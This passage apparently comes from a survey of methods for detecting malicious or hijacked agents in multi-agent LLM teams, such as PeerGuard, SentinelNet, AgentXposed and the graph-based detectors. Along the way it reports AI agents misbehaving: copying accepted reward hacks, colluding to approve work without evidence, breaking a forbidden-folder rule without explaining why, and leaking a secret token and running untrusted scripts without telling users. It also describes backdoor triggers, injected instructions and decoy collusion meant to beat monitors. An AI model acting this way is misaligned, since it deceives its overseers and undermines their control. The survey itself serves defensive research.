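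Monitors with nearly the same AUROC can differ greatly on this measure. Two monitors for decomposition attacks, both using Gemma 4, had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.907. The first caught 94% of the attacks within the limit, but the second had no usable threshold. It gave the highest possible score to about 15% of the harmless transcripts, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many of them. Coarse scores cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave each transcript a single whole-number rating, had an AUROC of 0.945 but caught only 55% of the attacks, because a threshold of 9 flagged too many harmless transcripts and only ratings of 10 could count.

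A 10% limit is also generous. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type tested with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold.

A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch no malicious cases. If 8% of honest cases score higher than every malicious one and the other 92% score lower, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of honest cases flags no malicious ones. In Gao's experiment on an agent that had just read a hostile tool result, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to flag 5% of the safe ones. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers the test too small to settle the matter, but it does show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high catch rate at a particular threshold.

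An operator needs enough clean runs to set the threshold. If the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent clean runs, the chance that more than 5% of future clean runs will exceed it is at most 0.95 to the power m. That chance falls below 5% once m reaches 59. Keeping the same 5% chance but allowing up to 10% of future clean runs to exceed the threshold takes 29 clean runs. One of Gao's experiments had 23 independent clean cases, too few for either limit. The calculation also assumes that future work resembles the clean runs. In the experiment with the hostile tool result, the thresholds were meant to flag 10% of safe cases but flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% of new ones.

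A catch rate does not measure when a monitor catches an attack unless researchers build timing into it. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the harm. The Gemma 4 monitor that caught the most decomposition attacks, 96%, placed its first flag inside the window in only 17% of them. The monitor with the best timing reached 50%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, mostly on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. An operator who suspects a planted agent might welcome an early flag, but would have less evidence for acting on it.

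### What published evaluations count

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen compute their own attack success rate, but they count different events over different populations, so a rate of 60% in one cannot be compared with 60% in another. Among the studies described earlier, Zhou and colleagues measure the share of agents that behave harmfully, while Wang and colleagues measure the share of attempts that produce a working malicious program. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-agent" or "per-run" attack success rate, and defining the event that counts as a success.

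Only 18 of the 44 works give an exact number of agents. Without that number, a reader cannot convert a rate per run into a rate per agent. If the errors are independent, false alarms in 40% of clean runs could mean a rate per agent of 5% in a team of ten or 16% in a team of three.

Team membership is fixed in 42 of the works, and the other two let agents create a limited number of new agents during a run. Fixed membership makes malicious agents simple to count. In a system where agents come and go, the share of malicious agents can change from minute to minute, and researchers have to decide whether a helper created by a malicious agent also counts as malicious. Results from fixed teams give little indication of how well a detector would work in such a system.

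Detectors of single hijacked agents have been tested in similar ways. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six used neither a second benchmark nor a separate source of data.

A detector that scores well on one benchmark can fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the words in one benchmark's transcripts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 there but only 0.520 on a second benchmark, about the same as guessing. It had learned differences in wording that the first benchmark's generator had introduced between honest and attacked transcripts. An existing monitor trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930 on the second, so detection there was possible. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 10% of the alarms raised by this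 monitor's standard rule would be correct.

### Stopping an attack without finding the attacker

A low attack success rate means that the adversary seldom got the intended result. It does not show that anyone identified the malicious agent, because attacks fail for many other reasons. Of the 7,281 recorded attacks on undefended agents that Abbasi and colleagues used, 4,987 (68%) failed. A reader who saw only the 32% success rate might assume that a moderately good detector had stopped the other attacks.

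In the software team, Reviewer 2 might reject Coder 3's weak generator because it breaks a formatting rule. The attack fails, but nobody suspects Coder 3, which can try again the next day. A filter might delete a harmful message without recording who sent it, or four honest coders might outvote the fifth. An operator who shut down the whole team at every alarm could bring the attack success rate close to zero and still not know which agent was responsible.

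Yang and colleagues point out that a success rate measured at the end of a run also does not show where the attack stopped. A defence that blocks the first malicious message gets the same score as one that acts after the attack has passed through several agents. To show that a defence finds the malicious agent, a study has to report per-agent recall and precision alongside the attack success rate, and compare that rate with the one in an undefended team.

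A detector with high recall may still be detecting something other than the culprit. In the prompt injection half of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, every transcript contains a hostile instruction, which the agent obeys in only some of them. A Gemma 4 monitor that judged the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. When the monitor judged only the agent's latest action, with the same conversation as context, the AUROC rose to 0.985. In a team, a monitor that judges whole conversations could flag every agent that received Coder 3's message, while one that judges the latest action would flag only the agents that acted on it. In the benchmark's transcripts, the agents that obeyed the instruction are honest ones misled by a tool result.

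## Detecting an agent from its outputs and its answers to questions

The simplest way to look for a malicious agent is to check each output at the hand-off, the point where one agent's work becomes another agent's input. The checker needs only the message and some standard to hold it to. Bappy and colleagues call such checks boundary verification. In the software team, they would work like this:

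- A content check keeps text from outside the team apart from the operator's instructions, so that Coder 2 doesn't take a sentence in a manual for an order.
- A delegation check compares the steps that agents carried out with the steps in the plan. If the plan includes tests and the log shows none, the planner can't close the task.
- An identity check asks for a credential, so that another process can't answer in Reviewer 1's place.

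Honest agents would sometimes fail these checks too. In one of the recorded runs without an attacker, an agent reported the results of a search it had never run. Four weaknesses of this sort accounted for 452 of the 836 errors that human annotators marked in the 147 runs, yet an existing scoring scheme gave every run the maximum security score.

Bappy and colleagues then tested attacks on their ten-agent pipeline, without boundary checks, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Depending on the model, doctored web content succeeded in 61% to 72% of attempts, impostor agents in 76% to 78%, false plans and review verdicts in 79% to 83%, and false signals that the work was finished in 81% to 86%. They call doctored web content the most effective attack, although it had the lowest success rate. The rates are hard to compare because each attack had its own definition of success.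 Despite its reviewing agents, the pipeline recovered from fewer than 10% of successful attacks that used web content or false completion signals.

The paper concludes that the weakness lies in the pipeline's design, not in the model. It bases this partly on a formula that defines attack success as the probability that a message breaks the relevant rule, with no term for the model. But the models write the messages, so that probability can still depend on the model. The experiment is better evidence that switching between these three models won't fix the problem. It didn't test the pipeline with boundary checks in place, so it doesn't show how much they would help.

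Coder 3 would probably pass all three checks, because it has the right credential, does the step the planner gave it and forwards no foreign instructions. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that every exchange in a run can be valid while the run as a whole becomes unsafe. To catch the weak reset codes, someone has to judge the code that Coder 3 wrote.

The check also has to finish before other agents see the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty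 record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. All of this happened without an adversary, so an operator should probably use an inline check, which holds a message back until the check is complete, and keep rejected work out of the shared record.

### Agents that review one another

An automated check can only enforce the rules its designers thought of. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to get sham proofs past the submission checker. The system added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. But some agents examined the suspicious proofs, warned the rest and proposed fixes.

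*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) turns this kind of scrutiny into a fixed procedure for detecting agents with a backdoor. Such an agent works normally until a particular cue appears in its input, then gives an answer that the adversary chose. The method relies on the agent giving that answer without reasoning its way to it.

1. Each agent answers the question using a template that makes it work through every option before choosing one.
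2. Each agent reads a colleague's reasoning and says whether it supports the colleague's answer.
3. The agents revise their answers in light of the comments.

In one example, two agents with the backdoor were asked which force keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun. Each explained that gravity was the right answer and then chose option C, electrical force. Each also noticed the contradiction in the other's reply, so a compromised agent can still be a useful reviewer.

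Fan and Li tested pairs of agents running GPT-4o or Llama 3 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. PeerGuard caught 77% to 97% of the answers to questions containing the cue. Agents given only a general instruction to think step by step caught 39% to 77%, so PeerGuard's template improves detection. On questions without the cue, PeerGuard raised false alarms on up to about 8% of answers. These rates are all per answer, and PeerGuard can't detect an agent whose cue never comes up, however many of its answers the other agents read.

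Fan and Li say that the method extends to larger teams, with every agent checked by all the others, but they tested only pairs. A more serious limit is that PeerGuard looks for answers that don't follow from the reasoning. The malicious agent that argued for the Battle of Uhud gave a coherent case for its wrong answer, so a reviewer looking for contradictions would have found none. The reviewer would have needed to know some history to catch the error.

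Reviewers may also stop asking for evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and Georgia Tech in which pairs of agents did ten tasks and judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after reading the full log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send no more than 1,000 per turn, so approval always broke the rules. The agents earned a shared bonus when their verdicts were correct. Across ten models, pairs colluded to approve work without the log in 94% of the sequences. Most of the work was correct, so these agents weren't covering up bad results, but a malicious agent would benefit from a partner used to approving work unseen. Reviewer 2 needs a channel big enough for the evidence, and perhaps no reward that depends on approving.

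### Keeping a credit record

PeerGuard judges one answer at a time, while SentinelNet remembers who gave poor answers. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, equip each protected agent with a small language model that scores its colleagues' messages. They trained the scorer on more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated debates, minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(R(r^{+})-R(r^{-})\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(R(r^{+})-R(r^{*})\big)$$

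R is the score, r⁺ is a sound response, r⁻ is a wrong or misleading one, and r* is a reference answer. The function σ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the scorer to rate sound responses above wrong or misleading ones. Feng and Pan say the second term keeps sound responses in line with the facts, though as written it rewards the scorer for rating them above the reference answer.

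During a debate, each protected agent does the following in every round:

1. It scores every message, given the question and a summary of the discussion so far.
2. It adds the k agents with the lowest scores to its own blacklist.
3. It ignores everyone on the list for the rest of the debate.

Each agent keeps its own list, so an adversary can't disable the defence by taking over one central monitor. Feng and Pan tested teams of eight agents, three of them malicious, with six kinds of attack, half of which were not in the scorer's training data. SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. These detailed results are lower than the figure in Feng and Pan's summary, which is close to 100% detection within two rounds. Against the three strongest attacks, the team's accuracy on its task reached 83% to 88%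 by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack.

A recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 10% give a precision of about 84% when three of eight agents are malicious, but would give only about 49% when one in ten is. The false positive rate would probably rise as well, because the method blocks k agents whether or not there are k attackers. Suppose k is 3, to match the tests. If only one of eight agents is malicious, each protected agent blocks at least two honest agents. In a team with no malicious agents, it blocks at least three.

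The scorer also learned from labels that recorded whether an answer was right. It will therefore lower the credit of an honest agent that makes mistakes, but may not lower that of a malicious agent that only prolongs the work. Few tasks in a software team have known correct answers, so somebody would first have to decide what counts as a good contribution.

### Profiling and questioning a suspect

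AgentXposed looks for changes in how an agent behaves and then questions it. Xie and colleagues base the agent's profile on HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They base the questioning on the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation.

First, a judge model reads what is known of an agent's role and its early messages and scores each trait from 1 to 10. No agent fills in a questionnaire. This gives the baseline s₀. As the work goes on, the judge updates the scores, and AgentXposed calculates the average change across the six traits:

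$$\bar{\Delta}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left|s_{i,t}^{(k)} - s_{i,0}^{(k)}\right|$$

Here i is the agent, t the turn and k the trait. If the average is greater than a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set to 1, questioning begins. With invented scores for Coder 3, the calculation might look like this:

| Trait | Baseline | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 7 | 4 | 3 |
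| Emotionality | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Extraversion | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Openness | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The changes add up to 7, and 7/6 is about 1.17, so AgentXposed would question Coder 3.

If only honesty-humility changed, it would have to move by seven points to pass the formula's threshold, although Xie and colleagues chose HEXACO largely because it includes that trait. The formula also ignores whether a trait rises or falls. An honest coder that found a serious bug might become three points more anxious, two points less agreeable and two points more conscientious, and would get the same 1.17 as Coder 3. An agent that behaves dishonestly from its first message may show no change, because its dishonesty is part of the baseline.

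In the last stage, AgentXposed writes questions for the particular agent based on the conversation so far and adapts them to each reply. The judge is instructed to press on inconsistencies, present evidence of possible deception, play down the seriousness of deceiving so that the agent will admit it, and ask why the agent disagrees with the group or favours a poor solution. The judge then updates the trait scores using the new replies and classifies the agent as malicious or not by how much the scores change. In the Battle of Uhud case, the agent answered in a conciliatory tone but avoided the question, which AgentXposed took as confirmation. The decision there rested on a weighted score of 1.50 compared with the team's average. The published formula includes neither weights nor a team average, so the working system evidently does more than the formula describes.

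### How well AgentXposed detects covert agents

Xie and colleagues ran the detector on saved dialogue logs from MMLU. The F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Team structure | Arguing for an inferior option | Presenting invention as consensus | Shifting the question | Prolonging the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 80.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Centralized | 77.9 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
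| Decentralized | 77.6 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 64.8 |

AgentXposed had an F1 above 89 for two undisguised attacks in centralized teams. A detector that flagged everyone in a team of three with one malicious member would score 50, so AgentXposed clearly detects some difference between malicious and honest agents. But when a malicious agent prolonged the work in a decentralized team, AgentXposed found only 56% of the malicious agents. Across the results in the table, between 16% and 25% of the agents it flagged were honest.

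The recall figures are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each cell is based on 80 malicious cases. For prolonged work, the gap in recall between layered and decentralized teams would then be 51 culprits caught versus 45, which could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues' suggestion that clear roles in layered teams make odd behaviour easier to spot is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it.

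The MMLU scores may not carry over to programming tasks such as HumanEval, because MMLU questions have one right answer among a few options and an agent that keeps arguing for a wrong one is fairly conspicuous. Saved logs also can't show whether the detector would have acted before the team settled on an answer. Xie and colleagues tried removing flagged agents or steering them back to their task, but detecting them is harder.

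### Do the personality scores matter?

Xie and colleagues cite research linking low honesty-humility in people to deceptive and exploitative behaviour. People's traits are fairly stable, so a sudden departure from them may mean something. But the agents in these teams were all copies of one model, so any difference in "personality" between them came from their instructions and the conversation, and new instructions could change it at once. It seems safer to read the scores as a summary of how an agent has recently been writing.

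The judge's instructions also suggest that it may simply be deciding whether the agent looks malicious and recording that as trait scores. Its HEXACO instructions are to look for dismissal of valid information, overcomplication, irrelevant factors and attempts to steer the group towards poor solutions, and to lower the honesty-humility score for deceptive behaviour. These are nearly the same as the covert behaviours in the test.

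Xie and colleagues compared HEXACO with two other personality models, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and HEXACO had the highest F1 in every setting. Some of its lead over the Big Five, which has no honesty-humility trait, may come from better instructions. The HEXACO instructions gave the judge a list of suspicious behaviours, while the Big Five instructions gave mostly hints about what high or low traits might mean. Myers-Briggs also beat the Big Five in 11 of the 12 combinations of behaviour and structure, although psychologists generally consider it a much weaker measure of people. That would be strange if the detector depended on measuring personality well. Testing a judge with the same list of warning signs but no traits would have settled whether the traits help, but the comparison covers only the three personality models.

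### Is the interrogation sound?

Psychologists have criticized the Reid technique even when it is used on people, because it treats evasiveness and discomfort as signs of lying, although innocent people often show both when accused. Interrogators who use it also start by presuming the suspect is guilty and play down the offence, which can lead innocent suspects to confess.

Language models often give way when someone insists that they are wrong. An honest agent with a minority view therefore looks stubborn if it keeps that view under questioning and inconsistent if it gives way, and either could move its scores further from the baseline. Xie and colleagues report results only for the whole procedure, so a reader can't tell whether the questioning corrected false alarms from the earlier stage or added new ones.

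### What an agent can say about its own reasons

Questioning an agent is useful only if its account of itself carries information. The best evidence that it does not is the Check Point experiment that Laurmaa describes. An agent working beside ten scripted teammates needed a file from a forbidden folder. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read its teammates' updates on a shared board. Because these updates were scripted, the researchers could change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

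Openly pressuring the agent to break the rule made it less likely to do so. In these runs, the agent opened the folder 33% of the time without any pressure. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and to 17% when one asked for a favour in return for earlier help. The rate rose when teammates promised to obey the rule and then reported breaking it, even though they asked nothing of the agent. One such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, the rate rose from 44% with no reversals to 74% with four and 98% with eight.

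If reversals never made the agent more obedient, at least 55% of the violations with eight reversals would not have happened without them (98 minus 44, divided by 98). Yet the agent never named a teammate as the reason for the more than 400 violations that followed a reversal. It gave no explanation for about 90% of them, and for the rest it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted.

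This result comes from one model in one scenario, as @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* notes, and Check Point sells software that monitors what agents do. The result also concerns explanations the agent offered on its own. Laurmaa doesn't describe anyone asking it why it had opened the folder.

Asking agents about their misconduct can reveal far more of it than waiting for them to report it. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment at AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of other agents offered help in exchange for the token and for running an untrusted script. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, 8 told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when the researchers asked. Agents disclosed 15 of the 117 script runs without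 prompting and admitted 109 when asked.

The AE Studio agents answered questions about what they had done, while AgentXposed tries to find out why an agent acted as it did. The AE Studio agents also had no instructions to deceive the questioner, which an injected agent might have. Questions are still useful when an operator can check the answers against a record. Asking Coder 3 whether it means harm is unlikely to help much, but if the operator asks which source of randomness its generator uses and which tests it ran, Reviewer 2 can check the answers against the code and the log.

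Check Point's own method looks more promising than an interview for finding the reasons behind an action. The experimenters found the teammates' influence by changing the messages on the board and running the task again. An operator with a full record of what Coder 1 read could similarly replay the task without Coder 3's messages and see whether Coder 1 still copies the bad generator.

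## Detecting an agent from the pattern of communication

To replay a task without Coder 3's messages, an operator needs a record of who wrote to whom. Several detectors use that record directly, judging each agent's messages alongside the messages it had already read. If Reviewer 2 praises the weak generator after reading Coder 3's note, it may only be repeating Coder 3's claim, whereas Coder 3 made the claim without having read it first.

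### Turning a conversation into a graph

A communication graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the second reads what the first writes. The software team's graph has 10 nodes and 14 edges.

These edges record which agents can influence each other but not what the agents wrote. The detectors therefore attach an embedding to each node, usually by running the agent's reply through a small language model called SentenceBERT. Some also attach embeddings to the edges, which matters if an agent writes different things to different agents.

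A graph neural network then computes new numbers for each node from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing, although it happens inside the detector and no agent sends anything. One step, or layer, has the form

$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}) : j \text{ writes to } i\big\}\Big)$$

Here h is an agent's numbers and e is an edge's numbers. The function ψ combines a neighbour's numbers with those of the connecting edge, AGGR pools the results over all neighbours, and COMB combines the pooled result with the agent's own numbers.

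Four members of the software team form a loop: the planner writes to Coder 3, Coder 3 to Reviewer 2, Reviewer 2 to the tester, and the tester to the planner. Suppose each agent's embedding is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent vouches for the weak generator. The table shows two ways to combine an agent's number with that of the agent whose messages it reads.

| Agent | Reads | Own number | Average of own and read | Own minus read |
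|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Tester | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Coder 3 | Planner | 0.9 | 0.50 | +0.8 |
| Reviewer 2 | Coder 3 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.1 |
| Tester | Reviewer 2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.1 |

Averaging makes Reviewer 2 look worst and lets the planner's innocent message mask Coder 3. A second round of averaging would give the tester (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80. Coder 3's original number has a weight of one quarter in that result, although Coder 3 and the tester have no direct link. Each layer therefore gives an agent information from one link further away but also blurs the differences between agents. Subtracting singles out Coder 3. A real network learns its weights from data, so it can end up averaging, subtracting or doing something in between.

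Subtraction has a weakness too. If Reviewer 2 had rejected the generator and scored 0.1, its difference would be −0.8, the same size as Coder 3's but with the opposite sign. A detector trained without labelled attacks has no basis for determining which sign indicates an attack.

### Learning from labelled attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network on conversations in which they knew which agents were malicious. Teams of GPT-4o-mini agents answered questions from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The teams had 20% to 100% of the possible communication links between agents. In some runs the attacked agents had instructions to spread misinformation, and in others the attack came through their tools or memories.

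At the end of each round, G-Safeguard does the following:

1. It embeds what each agent has said so far and the messages sent along each edge.
2. It runs the graph through the network and turns each agent's final numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack.
3. It cuts the outgoing edges of the agents it flags, so that nobody receives their messages in the next round.

Wang and colleagues mostly report the attack success rate, here the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly. Among GPT-4o-mini agents connected in a chain and answering CommonsenseQA, the rate was 29.1% at the start. After three more rounds, it was 45.9% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star, the final rate was 74.4% without G-Safeguard and 29.1% with it. G-Safeguard stopped nearly all of the spread in these teams but removed little of the harm present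 at the start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

When the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with the G-Safeguard defence than without it in all four topologies tested (in the chain, for example, 29.2% with it and 20.8% without). The detector was trained only on GPT-4o-mini conversations, so it may have cut off honest Claude agents that were holding back the attack, but the attack success rates aren't enough to confirm this.

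G-Safeguard may also flag a carrier, because Wang and colleagues count honest agents corrupted by harmful messages as attacked. The set of attacked agents therefore grows from round to round, and Reviewer 2 joins Coder 3 in it once Reviewer 2 believes the note. INFA-Guard, a later defence by Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes attackers from infected agents.

### Learning from honest teams

Labelled attacks are hard to find outside a laboratory, but BlindGuard needs only records of normal work. For each agent, it joins the agent's own embedding with the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average of the whole team's. An agent that agrees with its neighbours can therefore still stand out from the team.

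Its stand-ins for malicious replies are honest embeddings x shifted in a random direction ε:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \lVert x_i \rVert \frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}$$

With α = 0.8, the setting in the experiments, the shift is 80% as long as the embedding itself. The network learns to place honest agents close together and the shifted ones far from them. In use, an agent's suspicion score is its average similarity to the N members of the team, with the sign reversed:

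$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

where z is the network's output for each agent. BlindGuard cuts off the three agents with the highest scores. Miao and colleagues chose three because every attacked team in their tests contained exactly three malicious agents, which a real operator would not know. They also tried a fixed threshold. It worked about as well in chains and trees, but in stars the attack success rate rose from 22.0% to 27.0% for false instructions and from 9.3% to 15.7% for false memories.

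BlindGuard's AUROC was at least 0.80 in 12 of the 24 combinations of attack and topology, and fell to 0.60 for tree-shaped teams doing school mathematics. Miao and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms other detectors that need no labels. That holds for most attacks, but on tool attacks PREM, a general-purpose graph detector, matched or beat it in all four topologies.

The graph may contribute less to detection than BlindGuard's design suggests. Miao and colleagues also applied the scoring rule directly to SentenceBERT embeddings, with no training and no information about links. Against false memories on CommonsenseQA, this simple version came within one to five points of BlindGuard's AUROC. Against false instructions, it was 7 to 20 points worse in three topologies but slightly better in the random one. But on a different set of false memories, removing the neighbour and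 team averages from BlindGuard made detection much worse. Knowing who talks to whom evidently helps against some attacks, but much of the signal comes from differences in what malicious agents write.

BlindGuard can also stop an attack while flagging the wrong agent, a mistake that the attack success rate does not capture. In one run with a star topology, the team had to say where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. A malicious agent at the edge sent a wrong answer to the hub, and BlindGuard flagged the hub, which was honest. Cutting off the hub still stopped the wrong answer from spreading.

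### Looking at single words

A single embedding of a long reply can hide a few harmful words. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces XG-Guard, a detector that embeds each token as well as the whole reply. XG-Guard averages the team's embeddings to get the "theme" of the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It trains only on honest conversations, learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than that of another.

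XG-Guard produces one score from whole replies and another from tokens. To combine them, it standardizes both and computes

$$s = \hat{s}^{\,\text{reply}} + \text{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\,\text{reply}}, \hat{s}^{\,\text{token}})\cdot \hat{s}^{\,\text{token}}$$

If the two scores rank agents in a similar order, the covariance is positive and the token score is added to the total. If they disagree, the covariance is negative and the token score is subtracted. Against tool attacks in a tree, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.996, but a plain average of the two scores, without this correction, had 0.483, slightly worse than chance. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a few striking words, which can pull the theme towards the attacker and make the honest agents look odd.

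Their experiments compare all three detectors on the same attacks. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUROC over four topologies.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (labelled attacks) | BlindGuard (honest teams) | XG-Guard (honest teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions, CommonsenseQA | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| False instructions, MMLU | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| False instructions, GSM8K | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
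| Misused tools | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, PoisonRAG | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, CommonsenseQA | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard without using labels, although not quite as close as Pan and colleagues say. For false instructions on CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was 0.87 in chains and just under 0.90 in trees, but they report that it was above 0.90 in all settings.

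XG-Guard can also show an operator which words raised an agent's score. In the published examples, it highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation marks, because the embedding of a comma reflects the words around it. Such conspicuous phrases suggest that the test attacks were fairly easy to recognize, and that an agent that avoided such language would be harder to catch.

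### Attacks missing from the training data

G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores depend on training it on the kind of attack being tested. When Miao and colleagues trained it on false instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for the same attack in their main experiment. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the same test, about as well as usual, because it isn't trained on attack examples. Despite its lower AUROC, G-Safeguard limited the damage as well as BlindGuard did in random graphs, where the attack success rate was 13.3% with either method. In the other three topologies, the rate was 7% to 9% with BlindGuard and 11% to 19% with G-Safeguard.

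The comparison covers only one change of attack on one set of questions, and it comes from the BlindGuard paper itself. But the result is unsurprising, because a supervised detector learns what separates the malicious agents in its training data from the honest ones, and a new attack may not share those features.

Detectors trained without labels rely on assumptions about honest teams instead of knowledge of attacks. BlindGuard and XG-Guard both assume that most members are honest, that honest members write similar things and that malicious ones write something different. The teams used to test them fit these assumptions well because every member answers the same question. In the software team, the planner writes task lists, the coders write code and the tester writes reports, so these detectors could easily flag an honest tester as malicious.

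BlindGuard flags some honest agents for their style. On a question about the chance that a student would have to hand in homework, it gave high scores to honest agents that replied with only a calculation or added their own assumptions. In a test on mixed-role teams built with the CAMEL framework, G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy, but all the agents were still answering multiple-choice questions.

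### Malicious agents that work together

Colluding agents can weaken a detector that looks for outliers, because they resemble one another. Suppose that two agents have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they disagree. In a team of ten with three colluders, a colluder's average similarity is 0.3 and an honest agent's is 0.7, so BlindGuard's rule picks the colluders. If the colluders persuade three honest agents, a colluder's average rises to 0.6, and the average for the four honest agents who still disagree falls to 0.4, so those four get the highest anomaly scores.

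Miao and colleagues tested a different form of collusion, in which one malicious agent acts as a decoy. Its colleagues see it post something unrelated to the question, while the other malicious agents quietly support the same wrong answer. The attack success rates after three rounds on CommonsenseQA were as follows:

| Topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.8% | 19.7% | 17.6% |
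| Chain | 31.8% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Star | 35.7% | 20.0% | 17.3% |

Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that BlindGuard resists decoys better than a detector trained on labelled attacks, but its lead is only one to three points. The decoy also had little chance of protecting its partners, because BlindGuard always flags three agents and there were three malicious ones. After flagging the decoy, BlindGuard could still flag the other two.

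The collusion was also weaker than an ordinary attack. Without any defence, false instructions on the same questions had reached 42% of agents in random graphs and chains and 50% in stars. In the collusion, one of the three attackers used its turn on something irrelevant, which hurt the adversary more than it helped. A harder test would use a detector that can flag fewer agents than there are attackers, or enough colluders to win a majority.

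### Following a conversation over time

BlindGuard and XG-Guard compare agents within a round, but how an agent changes between rounds can also reveal that it is malicious. GUARDIAN (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) has a separate node for each agent in each round. Coder 3 in round 1 and Coder 3 in round 2 are two nodes, and edges run from the messages of one round to the agents that read them in the next.

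GUARDIAN compresses this graph and then tries to reconstruct it. A model trained to reconstruct ordinary conversations should do worse on unusual ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the suspicion score. In each round, the detector works in four steps:

1. A graph neural network with two layers summarizes each agent and its surroundings.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the summaries from all rounds so far.
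3. One decoder reconstructs each agent's embedding and another reconstructs the links.
4. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest error, and the remaining agents continue.

The reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \alpha L_{\text{embeddings}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{links}}$$

and GUARDIAN worked best with α between 0.3 and 0.5. It needs neither labels nor a stock of clean runs, because it keeps training on earlier rounds after removing the agents it has flagged. But if it misses a malicious agent early on, that agent's messages become part of what it learns to reconstruct.

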